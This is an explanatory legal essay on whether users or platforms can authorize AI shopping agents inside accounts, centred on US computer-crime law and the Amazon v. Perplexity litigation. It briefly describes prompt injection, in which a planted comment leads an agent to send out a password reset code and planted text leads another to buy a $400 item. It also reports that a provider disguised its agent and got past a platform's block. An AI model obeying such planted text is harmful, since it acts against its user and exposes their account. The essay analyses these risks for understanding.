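# Whose permission counts when an AI agent acts inside a user's account

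## Users, platforms and AI agents: what each can permit

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating websites, programs or accounts. For example, a person can tell an AI agent what kind of toaster to look for and how much to spend, and it will search the shop, compare models, fill in the order form and pay. Two parties have a stake in the account the agent uses. The user, or account holder, opened the account and holds the password. The platform is the company that hosts the account and sets its terms. A third party, the agent provider, makes or runs the AI agent.

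Problems arise when the user permits an AI agent to act but the platform forbids it, or when both permit it and the agent does something neither expected. The first kind of conflict reached a United States appeals court in 2026, after Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser has a built-in shopping agent. Judges can draw on computer-crime statutes, contract law, the law of agency, and rules on messages, digital estates and bank accounts. Most of these laws are older than AI agents, and they differ on whose permission counts.

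### What an account is

An account is a record on the platform's computers. According to the *Glossary* of digital-identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an account contains information about the user and a record of the user's authenticators, meaning things the user possesses and controls, such as a password. Shop accounts hold much more. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan D. Smith (2026) quoted Amazon's list of what customers do in their accounts: manage orders, store payment information and delivery addresses, receive recommendations, track purchases and process returns. The user has permission to use the record on terms the platform wrote, but owns none of the systems behind it.

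Signing in with a password opens a session. The browser then sends a secret with each request to show the platform that the request belongs to the same sign-in. This secret is usually stored in a small file called a cookie. Anything that can act through that browser can therefore act as the user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on attacks against browser agents, defines the session as the browser state that "authenticates the agent's requests as the user".

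### Three ways to operate an account

A local agent reaches the platform from the user's device, usually through the user's browser. At each step, the software around the AI model sends it the current page, as text or as a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing a word, which the software carries out. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) separates browsers that have the agent built in, such as Perplexity's Comet, from agents that drive an ordinary browser from outside. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension to a browser the user already has. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, it reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that it works through the user's existing logins.

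"Local" describes where the requests to the platform come from, but the processing may well happen elsewhere. As Smith described it, Comet's agent takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the shop. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers directly.

A cloud agent works in a browser on the provider's servers. When OpenAI launched one in July 2026, the agent stopped at any page that required a sign-in, according to that month's version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August, users could sign it in to their accounts. In a later version of the page, OpenAI describes a secure form that sends the username and password straight to the remote browser without showing them to the model; the sign-in lasts for future tasks until it expires. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*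 notes that the agent can keep working after the user has switched off the computer.

The remaining route is a programming interface, a set of commands that many platforms let outside software send directly, without using web pages. The AI agent presents an access token, a credential that lets software use an account within stated limits without the user's password. Calendar apps have worked this way for years, and South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, see no great difference when an AI agent asks for the same access. This route already includes the platform's permission. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, note that the platform decides which commands exist, which data they return, how often software may call them and what terms developers must accept.

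The routes can also be combined. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that some websites now offer tools that ChatGPT can run inside the user's signed-in session, for example to update a shopping cart.

How a platform can refuse AI agents depends on the route they use. It can block access through its programming interface by declining to issue a token. Requests from a cloud agent come from the provider's machines, and OpenAI signs those from its cloud browser so that websites can recognize them and set permissions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work’s Cloud browser allowlisting*. Local agents are much harder to spot, because they connect from the user's home and many send the same generic browser label as ordinary Chrome. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven AI agents, some local and some cloud-based, and 56 students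 booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Bot detection sold by the internet company Cloudflare caught one of the seven agents. The researchers' classifier caught all of them, mainly from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, though later agents may learn to do this more like people. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, observe that platforms have turned to legal action as their technical barriers have weakened.

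### Who is this, and what may they do?

Authentication is the process of verifying who someone is, while authorization determines what they may do. A password is used only for authentication, and it verifies identity indirectly, by showing that whoever entered it controls it. A local agent in a signed-in browser doesn't even have to enter the password, because the user already has. The platform checks that the session is valid and serves the page.

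The platform can't tell from that exchange whether the user wanted this purchase, or whether a person or a program clicked the button. NIST defines "authorize" as a decision to grant access, typically an automated one, but doesn't specify who makes the decision. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions how an AI agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how systems should handle software that acts "on behalf of" someone. The paper limits its first project to AI agents inside businesses and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. To a shop, a customer's AI agent is roughly an external agent of this kind.

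The word "agent" causes a separate confusion. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. An AI agent is software, and calling it an agent does not make it a legal agent. Smith described Perplexity's agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", referring to one computer-crime statute. Writers on the subject often treat an AI agent as both a tool and a legal agent. Pattison and colleagues compare it to a browser that the user chooses, and a few lines later rely on the duties of loyalty, care and obedience that agency law imposes on legal agents. A browser has no such duties, so if the AI agent is only a browser, they have to fall on someone else, presumably the provider.

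### Four questions inside "permission"

Whether an AI agent has permission can mean any of four things, and having permission in one sense does not imply having it in the others.

The user and the platform each have a claim to decide whether an AI agent may enter the account at all. The user was given the account and the means to open it, and the platform owns the computers. Most of the litigation so far is about this question.

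The user's instruction and the account's own privileges both limit what an AI agent may do, since users cannot hand over powers they lack. The platform's terms may add more limits. Providers also set limits through design. OpenAI, for example, built its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before steps that are hard to undo or that create a financial or legal commitment. Some limits are more reliable than others. South and colleagues warn against giving an AI agent a credit card number and asking it to stay within budget, because the limit then depends on the AI agent's reliability. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

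If an AI agent orders a toaster, the user may have to pay for it. The user can say what they told the agent to do, and the seller can say how the order looked to them. A court decides under contract and agency law whether the order binds the user, so neither the user's private intention nor the platform's rule on bots necessarily settles the question.

If something goes wrong, the loss could fall on the user, the platform, the seller, the provider or the bank behind the card. Each can try to shift the loss to others by contract, but statutes sometimes override those contracts. Deciding whether an agent may enter an account does not necessarily settle who bears the loss. Smith ruled only on entry and left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, which are civil suits over harm.

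Third parties also have a stake, because the account contains their data. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with messaging, using the dispute between the Chinese platform WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao as their messaging example. An AI agent that summarizes a group chat reads what every member wrote, though only one of them agreed to it. Even a shopping account may hold the address of a relative who once received a gift, and a screenshot of the order page could send that address to the agent's provider. These people have the best claim to be heard on whether the agent may enter the account and what it may read. In practice nobody asks them, and the platform tends to speak for them when doing so helps its own case.

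### The plain case for each side

The user's best argument is that they are already allowed to do all of this by hand. McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a commentary from before the appeal ruling, asks why someone who can log in to Amazon and buy a toaster should not save time by letting software do it. Pattison and colleagues provide a theory for this argument, in which a delegate claims no new right and only exercises a right the principal already has.

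Platforms may stop users from lending their access to a friend, which suggests they may also stop users from lending it to software. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. That is true of the software but less true of the company behind it, which can gain from the arrangement even if it would never have bought anything itself. McCarthy, who sides with the user, says that online shops also earn money from advertising, product placement and upselling, and that some could lose their livelihood if people shop through AI companies' products instead.

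The platform's best argument is that it owns the machines and is responsible for their security. It has to notice when a thief takes over an account, and automated use can make the signs harder to detect. Automated use can also differ from manual use in more than speed. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an AI agent working on a single user's query may produce 20 times the traffic of a human. That figure is secondhand and comes from interested parties, and Pattison and colleagues attribute most of the documented load to programs that collect training data, which don't act for any user. Still, McCarthy accepts that platforms have a real interest in account security, fraud prevention and knowing when software is moving through customers' accounts.

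Zhang and Xu point out that the same restriction on AI agents can protect both a platform's servers and its revenue. This weakens the platform's case for a ban. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. On these facts, security gives a platform a good reason to refuse AI agents that cause harm or hide what they are, but a weaker reason to refuse every AI agent except its own.

### Four test cases

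The following sections apply each legal rule to the same purchase, an example from McCarthy. A user tells an AI agent to buy a toaster for under $100, with slots wide enough for bagels, at least 1,000 reviews and a rating of 4.7 or higher. If one model is clearly the best, the AI agent should buy it. Otherwise, it should put the best candidate in the cart and let the user decide.

- Case 1: A local agent, working in the user's signed-in browser, buys a toaster that fits the instruction. The platform has said nothing about AI agents.
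- Case 2: The same local agent buys the same toaster, but the platform has forbidden AI agents and has told the provider so. The user still wants the purchase.
- Case 3: The platform has forbidden AI agents and told the provider, as in case 2, but the user has a cloud agent. The provider's servers, and not the user's computer, contact the platform.
- Case 4: The user and the platform both permit the AI agent. While it compares reviews, it reads a planted text telling it to order something else, and it buys a $400 coffee machine.

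Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the platform's attitude, and cases 2 and 3 differ only in which machine contacts the platform. If a rule gives different answers in cases 2 and 3, the outcome depends on that technical difference, because the user's wishes and the platform's objection are the same in both.

The dispute in case 4 is over the AI agent's act, whether it binds the user, and the $400. Nobody disputes that the agent could enter. The agent was tricked by prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. *ChatGPT agent*, an OpenAI help page for a product since withdrawn, gives the example of an AI agent that comes across a malicious comment while looking for a restaurant. The comment directs it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile website. OpenAI had built in confirmations, monitoring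 and a mode that required the user to watch, but it still told users that these measures did not remove all the risk.

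## When a platform forbids what the user allows: authorization in computer-crime law

In case 2, the user wants the AI agent to buy the toaster, but the platform has told the provider to keep its agent out. Amazon sued Perplexity over this kind of conflict under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and under a similar California law. Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 to protect government and bank computers from intruders, and extended it to private computers two years later. It now covers nearly every computer connected to the internet.

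### What a platform has to prove

Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what is authorized, and obtain information by doing so. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, treated a website's servers as protected computers. An AI agent obtains information as soon as it reads an order page, so most disputes are about whether the access was authorized.

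A platform can also sue for compensation or an injunction (a court order to stop) if the violation caused it damage or loss. It must meet one of several further conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Under the Act, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while a service was down.

One toaster order won't cost a shop $5,000, but the staff time spent investigating a shopping agent could. Facebook met the loss requirement in a 2016 case because an employee had spent many hours investigating and responding to the intrusion, according to Fenwick's *The Ninth Circuit Holds That Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease*. The Supreme Court has since described the harms behind such claims as "technological", giving corrupted files as an example. If courts apply that strictly, the cost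 of investigating an agent that causes no such harm may not count.

Congress didn't define "without authorization" or specify whose authorization counts. Judges have used a dictionary definition, "permission or power granted by an authority", which doesn't specify who that authority is. This rarely matters, because in the typical case, such as a thief guessing a password, neither the user nor the platform has given permission. The question becomes decisive when the user allows access that the platform forbids. The same words define both the crime and the civil claim, so a reading that helps platforms in civil suits also lets prosecutors charge more conduct.

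### A borrowed password

David Nosal was leaving the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor. The firm ended his access to its computers in December 2004, and ended the access of two colleagues, Becky Christian and Mark Jacobson, when they left. They still wanted Searcher, the firm's database of more than a million executives. Nosal's former assistant, who had stayed at the firm, could still use it. On three occasions in 2005, Christian or Jacobson logged in with the assistant's password, with the assistant's permission. A jury convicted Nosal as an accomplice, though he did not log in himself.

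The Ninth Circuit upheld the hacking convictions 2–1 in 2016. The appendix to the *Nosal petition* (2017), Nosal's request for Supreme Court review, reprints both opinions. Judge McKeown held for the majority that people whose access the owner has clearly revoked cannot get back in through someone else's account. The assistant was allowed to use the database but had no power to readmit people the firm had shut out. Otherwise, McKeown reasoned, an employee could hand out passwords to competitors or bank robbers, and no hacking conspiracy that included an insider would violate the Act.

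Judge Reinhardt, dissenting, thought the majority had skipped the real question, which was "not what authorization is but who is entitled to give it". He thought either the system owner or a legitimate account holder could give it. He reasoned that a visitor invited in by a houseguest isn't guilty of breaking and entering, even if the homeowner objects. He also imagined a bank that forbids anyone but the customer to use an account, and a husband who gives his wife the password so that she can pay a bill. If she knows the bank's rule, she seems to be in the same position as Nosal's colleagues. Since courts must resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, Reinhardt chose the reading under which she commits no crime.

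McKeown replied that the crime in Nosal's case required intent to defraud, which family password sharing lacks. But that does little to protect people who share passwords from section 1030(a)(2), which has no such requirement, because "without authorization" has to mean the same thing throughout the Act, as Reinhardt pointed out.

Nobody at Nosal's trial disputed that permission had to come from Korn/Ferry, but McKeown accepted that its source might be disputed in other cases. She also left undecided cases where the revocation was less stark and the access through an authorized person was more sympathetic. Employers give their staff accounts to do the employer's work, but shoppers use their accounts for their own purposes, so it is less obvious that only the company can give permission.

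### Two permissions for one vault

Later in 2016, the Ninth Circuit finalized its ruling in a dispute between Facebook and Power Ventures over consumer accounts. Power ran a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks. Its users gave it their Facebook usernames and passwords, and Power used its access to send messages promoting its site. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power got around the block and continued.

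In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani*, usually known as Power Ventures, Graber (2016) accepted that Power had implied permission at first, because its users had consented and Facebook had not objected. After Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its computers.

Graber compared this to borrowing a friend's jewelry from a bank's safe-deposit box. The friend agrees, but the borrower arrives with a shotgun and the bank orders the borrower off the premises. The borrower then needs permission from both the friend and the bank to open the box. The commentary *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), from a blog on trade-secrets law, criticizes the analogy for lacking nuance.

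In Graber's analogy, the bank has a good reason to turn away the customer's friend, who is carrying a shotgun. But under Graber's rule a platform doesn't need a reason, so a bank that rented out jewelry could also turn away an unarmed friend to limit competition. Reinhardt's houseguest and Graber's bank customer can both let someone in if the owner hasn't objected. The analogies differ on what happens after the owner objects, and neither proves whether an online account is more like a house or a bank.

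Graber did limit the platform's power, writing that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A general ban in terms that few people read therefore carries much less legal weight than a letter telling a particular company to stay out.

### A permitted act by a forbidden method

A user who may buy a toaster by hand might argue that using software changes only the method. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in Oracle v. Rimini Street in 2018, though under the computer-crime statutes of California and Nevada. Rimini competed with Oracle to sell support for Oracle's software. It downloaded support files for customers who were entitled to them, but used automated tools that Oracle's website terms prohibited. The court held that taking data by a prohibited method does not violate those statutes if the taking itself is generally permitted.

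This only partly helps an agent provider. The court started from Rimini's permission to take the files, whereas a platform in case 2 denies that the provider has any permission. If an AI agent's entry counts as the user's own, the platform's ban resembles Oracle's rule about how the files could be taken, but if the provider enters as a separate party, Power Ventures is the closer precedent.

### Gates, open and closed

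In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, violated the Act by looking up a license plate for money in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren's motive was improper, but he was allowed to access the database, so he had not violated the Act.

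Justice Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter a given area within it. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password check, or could also be a written policy.

Both sides can use this image. The user can argue that the password opened the gate and the software went through it in a valid session. The platform can reply that the gate was open to the user but closed to the provider, as its letter made clear. Van Buren used his own credentials, so the Court did not have to decide whether one person can open a gate for another.

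The Ninth Circuit applied the idea to public web pages in hiQ v. LinkedIn. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their workers' skills and likelihood of leaving. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block hiQ's software, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The court distinguished computers open to everyone, computers that require permission the visitor has, and computers that require permission the visitor lacks. Public profiles have no gate and belong in the first category, so the court thought that accessing them was probably not "without authorization", even after the letter.

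That ruling was preliminary, and LinkedIn later won a contract claim over the same conduct. Still, an AI agent can probably compare toasters on a shop's public pages without violating the CFAA, even if the shop has written to the agent's provider to object. The risk begins when the agent signs in, because the court distinguished Power Ventures on the ground that Facebook's passwords protected the data Power had gathered.

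### Amazon and Perplexity

According to Amazon's complaint, Amazon asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop using AI agents to buy goods in Amazon's store, and Perplexity agreed. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser working in customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical block, and within a day Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31 and sued on November 4.

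Amazon's terms allowed AI agents only on the public parts of its website and required them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon*. Perplexity's Comet agent worked in signed-in accounts, and Amazon said it couldn't tell the agent's activity from a human customer's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* reports Perplexity's response that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that weakened Amazon's advertising and upselling.

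On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, for which it had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win and faced harm that money could not later repair. Chesney relied on Power Ventures and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and had continued after the letter. Amazon's spending on its response satisfied the loss requirement. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the customer data its agents had collected there.

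The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction about a week later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Vs. Perplexity*. It vacated the injunction in August, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Power Ventures still governs in the Ninth Circuit when a company itself accesses a platform's computers.

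McCarthy had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort", mainly because Chesney did not analyze delegation. She did not ask whether an AI agent resembles a browser or a human assistant with borrowed credentials, whether agency law matters, or whether shopping at a user's direction differs from collecting data. Perplexity had argued that an injunction would harm consumer choice and innovation. Chesney answered that the public has an interest in preventing unauthorized access, but this assumes that the access was unauthorized.

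McCarthy also finds the comparison with Power Ventures imperfect. Power imported people's data into a competing service and used their social networks to advertise itself, whereas Comet's users were still shopping at Amazon. The difference is real, but Graber's rule depended on Facebook's objection and did not require a court to ask whose purposes the visitor served. A district judge has to follow that rule even if it is a bad one. Perplexity's own conduct also hurt its case, and TOTM's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* describes the facts as "not especially favorable to Perplexity".

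Chesney's treatment of loss is harder to defend. McCarthy notes that Chesney acknowledged the Supreme Court's reference to technological harms, then decided for Amazon without explaining why its investigation costs still qualified. A test that required technological harm would protect useful software that causes none. It might not have saved Perplexity, though, because courts applying California's statute have long accepted the costs of investigating and responding.

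### Entering on the user's behalf

The law professor Orin Kerr developed the main alternative to Graber's rule. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) argued that when a system requires a sign-in, access is authorized if it is by the account holder or the account holder's legal agent. Someone who borrows a password is therefore authorized only while acting for the person who lent it.

Kerr once set up an email account for students' assignments and gave an assistant the password so that she could collect them. She was acting for Kerr, so she had the same right to enter the account. By contrast, a man named Rich paid an employee of a LendingTree customer for a password to LendingTree's website, then used the account for his own profit. Kerr sees this as no different from using a stolen password. The same distinction exists in physical trespass, where a neighbor with a key may come in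 to water the plants but not to snoop.

This gives account holders some power to delegate, but they can't admit anyone they like. If they could lend access for any purpose, the computer owner's decision to give an account to one person and not another would mean nothing. In *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr used the test to defend the Nosal result while answering Reinhardt. The wife who pays her husband's bill acts for him, whereas Christian and Jacobson were working for themselves.

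The post appeared before the court ruled on Power Ventures, and Kerr thought the case could go either way. One option was to hold that Facebook's letter and block had not revoked any authorization, because Facebook had left its users' accounts open. On that view, a platform that wants to keep out a customer's legal agent has to cancel the customer's account. That would be harsh on the customer, but the platform would also lose a sale, which would give it a reason to cancel accounts sparingly.

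Applied to shopping, Kerr's test favors a provider whose software buys what the user ordered. The provider may also earn a fee, but a paid helper can still act for someone else, and Kerr's assistant was presumably paid too. The provider's case is weaker if it keeps pages from the account to build another product, because that use of the data serves the provider rather than the user's order. Power's promotional messages had the same weakness.

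The test is least certain in case 2. Kerr acknowledged that Korn/Ferry's revocation could be read to bar its former employees even if they had been acting for the assistant. If an owner can exclude legal agents that way, a platform's letter may defeat the user's delegation, and the result is close to Graber's rule. The user wins only if courts also require the platform to act against the account itself.

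After the appeal argument in June 2026, Kerr (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *AI Agents and the CFAA* about whether a shop login is a gate at all. The Facebook passwords in Power Ventures gave access to private messages, and Van Buren searched a sensitive police database. Many shops, by contrast, use accounts mainly to track customers, target advertising or calculate shipping. A password that serves only those purposes may not mark out a private space in the sense the earlier cases required.

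Kerr's doubt is stronger for an account that does little more than unlock a discount than for an Amazon account, which holds saved cards and addresses that a stranger should not see. But much of what the Amazon password keeps private is the customer's own information, and the customer chose to let the AI agent in.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon's best answer is that customers can decide what to buy, but can't judge for the platform whether a provider's systems are safe. On appeal, Amazon stressed that Comet did not disclose when its agent was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Hidden automation makes stolen accounts harder to detect, and customers may well blame the platform if the provider's copy of their data leaks.

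A rule requiring both permissions lets the platform act before such harm occurs. It also gives fair warning. Reinhardt worried about people who had never read a platform's terms, but a company that has received a cease-and-desist letter knows the platform has refused permission. Customers lose convenience, but they can still make purchases themselves.

These arguments would justify shutting out AI agents that hide their identity or handle data carelessly, but Amazon's terms kept even agents that identified themselves out of customers' accounts. McCarthy wants courts to distinguish malicious automation from disclosed software that a user directs. Under Power Ventures, a platform may exclude both without showing that security was the reason.

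### Britain asks who controls access

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more explicit about whose permission counts. Under section 17, access to a program or data is unauthorized if the person accessing it is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. A court therefore has to decide who is entitled to control access, which is close to the question Reinhardt accused the majority of skipping.

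The platform clearly controls access to its own software. Who controls access to the account's contents is less clear, since several people can be entitled to control access to the same data, and consent from any one of them is enough. If a court accepted that customers control access to their own order history, a customer could let an AI agent read it over the platform's objection. Letting the agent place an order is harder to defend, because that also runs the platform's software.

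The consent must also cover the kind of access in question. In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard a case about an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but had opened others. It held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same sort. A platform might argue similarly that letting a customer in does not mean letting in a provider's software, though that argument distinguishes between visitors rather than sets of data. The Act creates only criminal offenses, so the platform could not sue for damages under it. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorized, and a letter from the platform would help them do so.

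### The toaster cases

The table assumes that the provider is the one who enters the account and that it does only what the user asked.

| Rule | Case 1: platform silent, local agent | Case 2: platform forbids, local agent | Case 3: platform forbids, cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| Reinhardt's dissent | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized |
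| Kerr's test | Authorized | Authorized, unless the platform can exclude legal agents | Authorized, unless the platform can exclude legal agents |
| UK section 17 | Probably authorized | Depends on whether the user is entitled to control access | Depends on whether the user is entitled to control access |

In case 1, the provider is in the same position as Power before Facebook's letter. The user has invited it in, and the platform has not objected. A clause against password sharing in the platform's general terms would probably not change this, since breaking terms of use is not enough by itself to create liability.

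The platform's letter in case 2 makes the provider's entry unauthorized under Power Ventures, even if the AI agent buys the right toaster and does no damage. To win a civil suit, the platform would have to prove its loss, most likely by adding up the cost of dealing with the provider's agents across many accounts. The user could conceivably be an accomplice, as Nosal was. But Nosal knew that Korn/Ferry had shut his colleagues out, whereas the user in case 2 may not know about the ban, because the platform has told only the provider.

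Using a cloud agent in case 3 changes nothing under any of these rules. The outcome depends on who gave permission and, in Kerr's test, on whom the provider was acting for. Which computer sent the request matters only if it affects who counts as entering.

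## Who enters the account: the user, the AI company or the software

A court has to consider permission only if the defendant entered the computer, and judges had usually assumed that the defendant did. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal between Amazon and Perplexity solely on the question of entry. Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, concluded that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had probably entered Amazon's computers. The panel therefore vacated the March injunction without deciding whether a user's permission is enough. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

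### How the Assistant buys a toaster

The shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser is an optional feature called the Assistant. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* counts the AI systems on Perplexity's servers as a third component, alongside the browser and the Assistant. The appeal was largely about how much those servers do.

Suppose a user has signed in to Amazon and asks the Assistant for a toaster under $100. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant sends Perplexity's servers a screenshot, the user's instruction and sometimes relevant browsing history. The servers determine the next step, such as opening a particular product, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser, which then requests the new page from Amazon.

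Smith quoted the clearest description of this system from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The digital-rights group filed the brief in support of Perplexity, along with the browser maker Mozilla and three other organizations. Amazon described the system similarly. According to the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

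Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's browser, Safari. It argued that when someone shops on Amazon in Safari, nobody thinks Apple has entered Amazon's computers, even if Safari fills in the address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously and takes its directions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also pointed to Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

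Each side is right about part of the process. Comet sends its requests from the user's machine, as Safari does, but Safari doesn't choose products for the user. Still, choosing a product is different from entering a shop. A friend who tells a shopper over the phone which toaster to buy has chosen the toaster but hasn't entered the shop.

### Why the user is the one who enters

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. Smith took "whoever" to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code. That definition lists individuals, corporations and other associations, but not software. Perplexity, as a company, can therefore violate the Act, but the Assistant can't, however advanced it is.

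Under Van Buren, access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. Smith asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get in, and concluded that the user had got in with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

Smith explained this last step only briefly. The owner of the machine that contacts the platform can't always be the one who enters, though the opinion could be read that way. Suppose a fraudster persuades a retiree to install remote-control software, then takes over the mouse and empties the retiree's bank account. Only the retiree's computer contacts the bank, yet it would be strange to hold that the fraudster never entered the bank's system.

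Smith left such cases open and did not decide whether a provider might, on different facts, control its agent in a way that gains entry to the account. So control can matter as well as the route the requests take. But Smith did not say how much control a provider would need, or why choosing the agent's next click from a server is not enough.

### Two precedents that did not settle the case

Amazon relied mainly on Power Ventures, in which the same court had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the earlier panel had assumed "without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook's computers and spent most of its analysis on authorization. A panel normally has to follow the court's earlier rulings, but a point an earlier panel merely assumed does not bind it in the same way. Smith could therefore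 leave Power Ventures in place and still decide against Amazon.

The distinction is less developed than it could have been. Smith conceded that the earlier opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's servers, and wrote that the two cases differ "in several respects" but explained only this one. A more practical difference is that Power collected users' Facebook passwords for its own website, while Comet's users sign in to Amazon from their own computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but noted that it did not overrule Power Ventures, as some had hoped it would.

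Perplexity relied on Meta v. BrandTotal, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in California. BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice 2021, recorded data that people received from Facebook during normal use and sent it to BrandTotal. The court declined to apply the CFAA because it found that the extension collected only what Meta had already sent to users and did not actively communicate with Meta's servers.

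Amazon answered that UpVoice only collected data passively, whereas the Assistant navigates the shop. Smith agreed that the Assistant appears to do more than that, so BrandTotal did not decide the case either. Facebook would have received the same requests if UpVoice had been switched off, but Amazon would not have received requests for those particular toasters at that moment without the Assistant.

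### Criminal liability for shoppers

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, as Reinhardt had in Nosal's case. The rule applies in civil suits under the Act too. Smith considered Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, to be novel and far from Congress's aim of preventing people from breaking into computers.

Amazon's reading could also have made its customers criminally liable. If Perplexity breaks the law when its agent enters Amazon, a customer who asks the agent to buy a toaster might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have exposed shoppers to that risk. Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, reported that one judge had raised a similar concern at the June hearing about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction.

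Smith's own reading still leaves some risk, because if the user is the one who enters, a court has to ask whether the user had permission. A customer with an open account and a valid password should be safe, since breaking a website's terms is not by itself hacking. This is less certain for a customer whom Amazon has personally told to stop using AI agents. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's commentary, asks in a note beneath it whether Amazon could now bring computer-crime claims against Perplexity's users.

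### The California claim and the evidence of harm

Amazon had a better textual argument under California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone to access it. The statute defines access to include causing input to a computer or causing it to process data. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant to open a particular page, and Amazon's computers then process the request, so on a natural reading Perplexity helped to cause that processing.

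Smith accepted that California's definition might be broader than the federal one, but said a court must still identify the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again concluded that this was the user. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because Smith did not explain why only one person can cause access. The user causes it by asking for a toaster, and Perplexity may also cause it by choosing the next page. California courts could read the statute differently, since a federal court's interpretation of state law doesn't bind them.

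To keep the injunction, Amazon also needed evidence of harm that money could not later repair. Its witnesses said that the Assistant might not select the best price, delivery method or product, which could damage Amazon's standing with customers. Smith found this too abstract, partly because customers who chose to use the Assistant might not blame Amazon for the results. Smith contrasted this with a case in which customs officers held goods that a company had already promised to new customers, which obviously damaged the company's goodwill.

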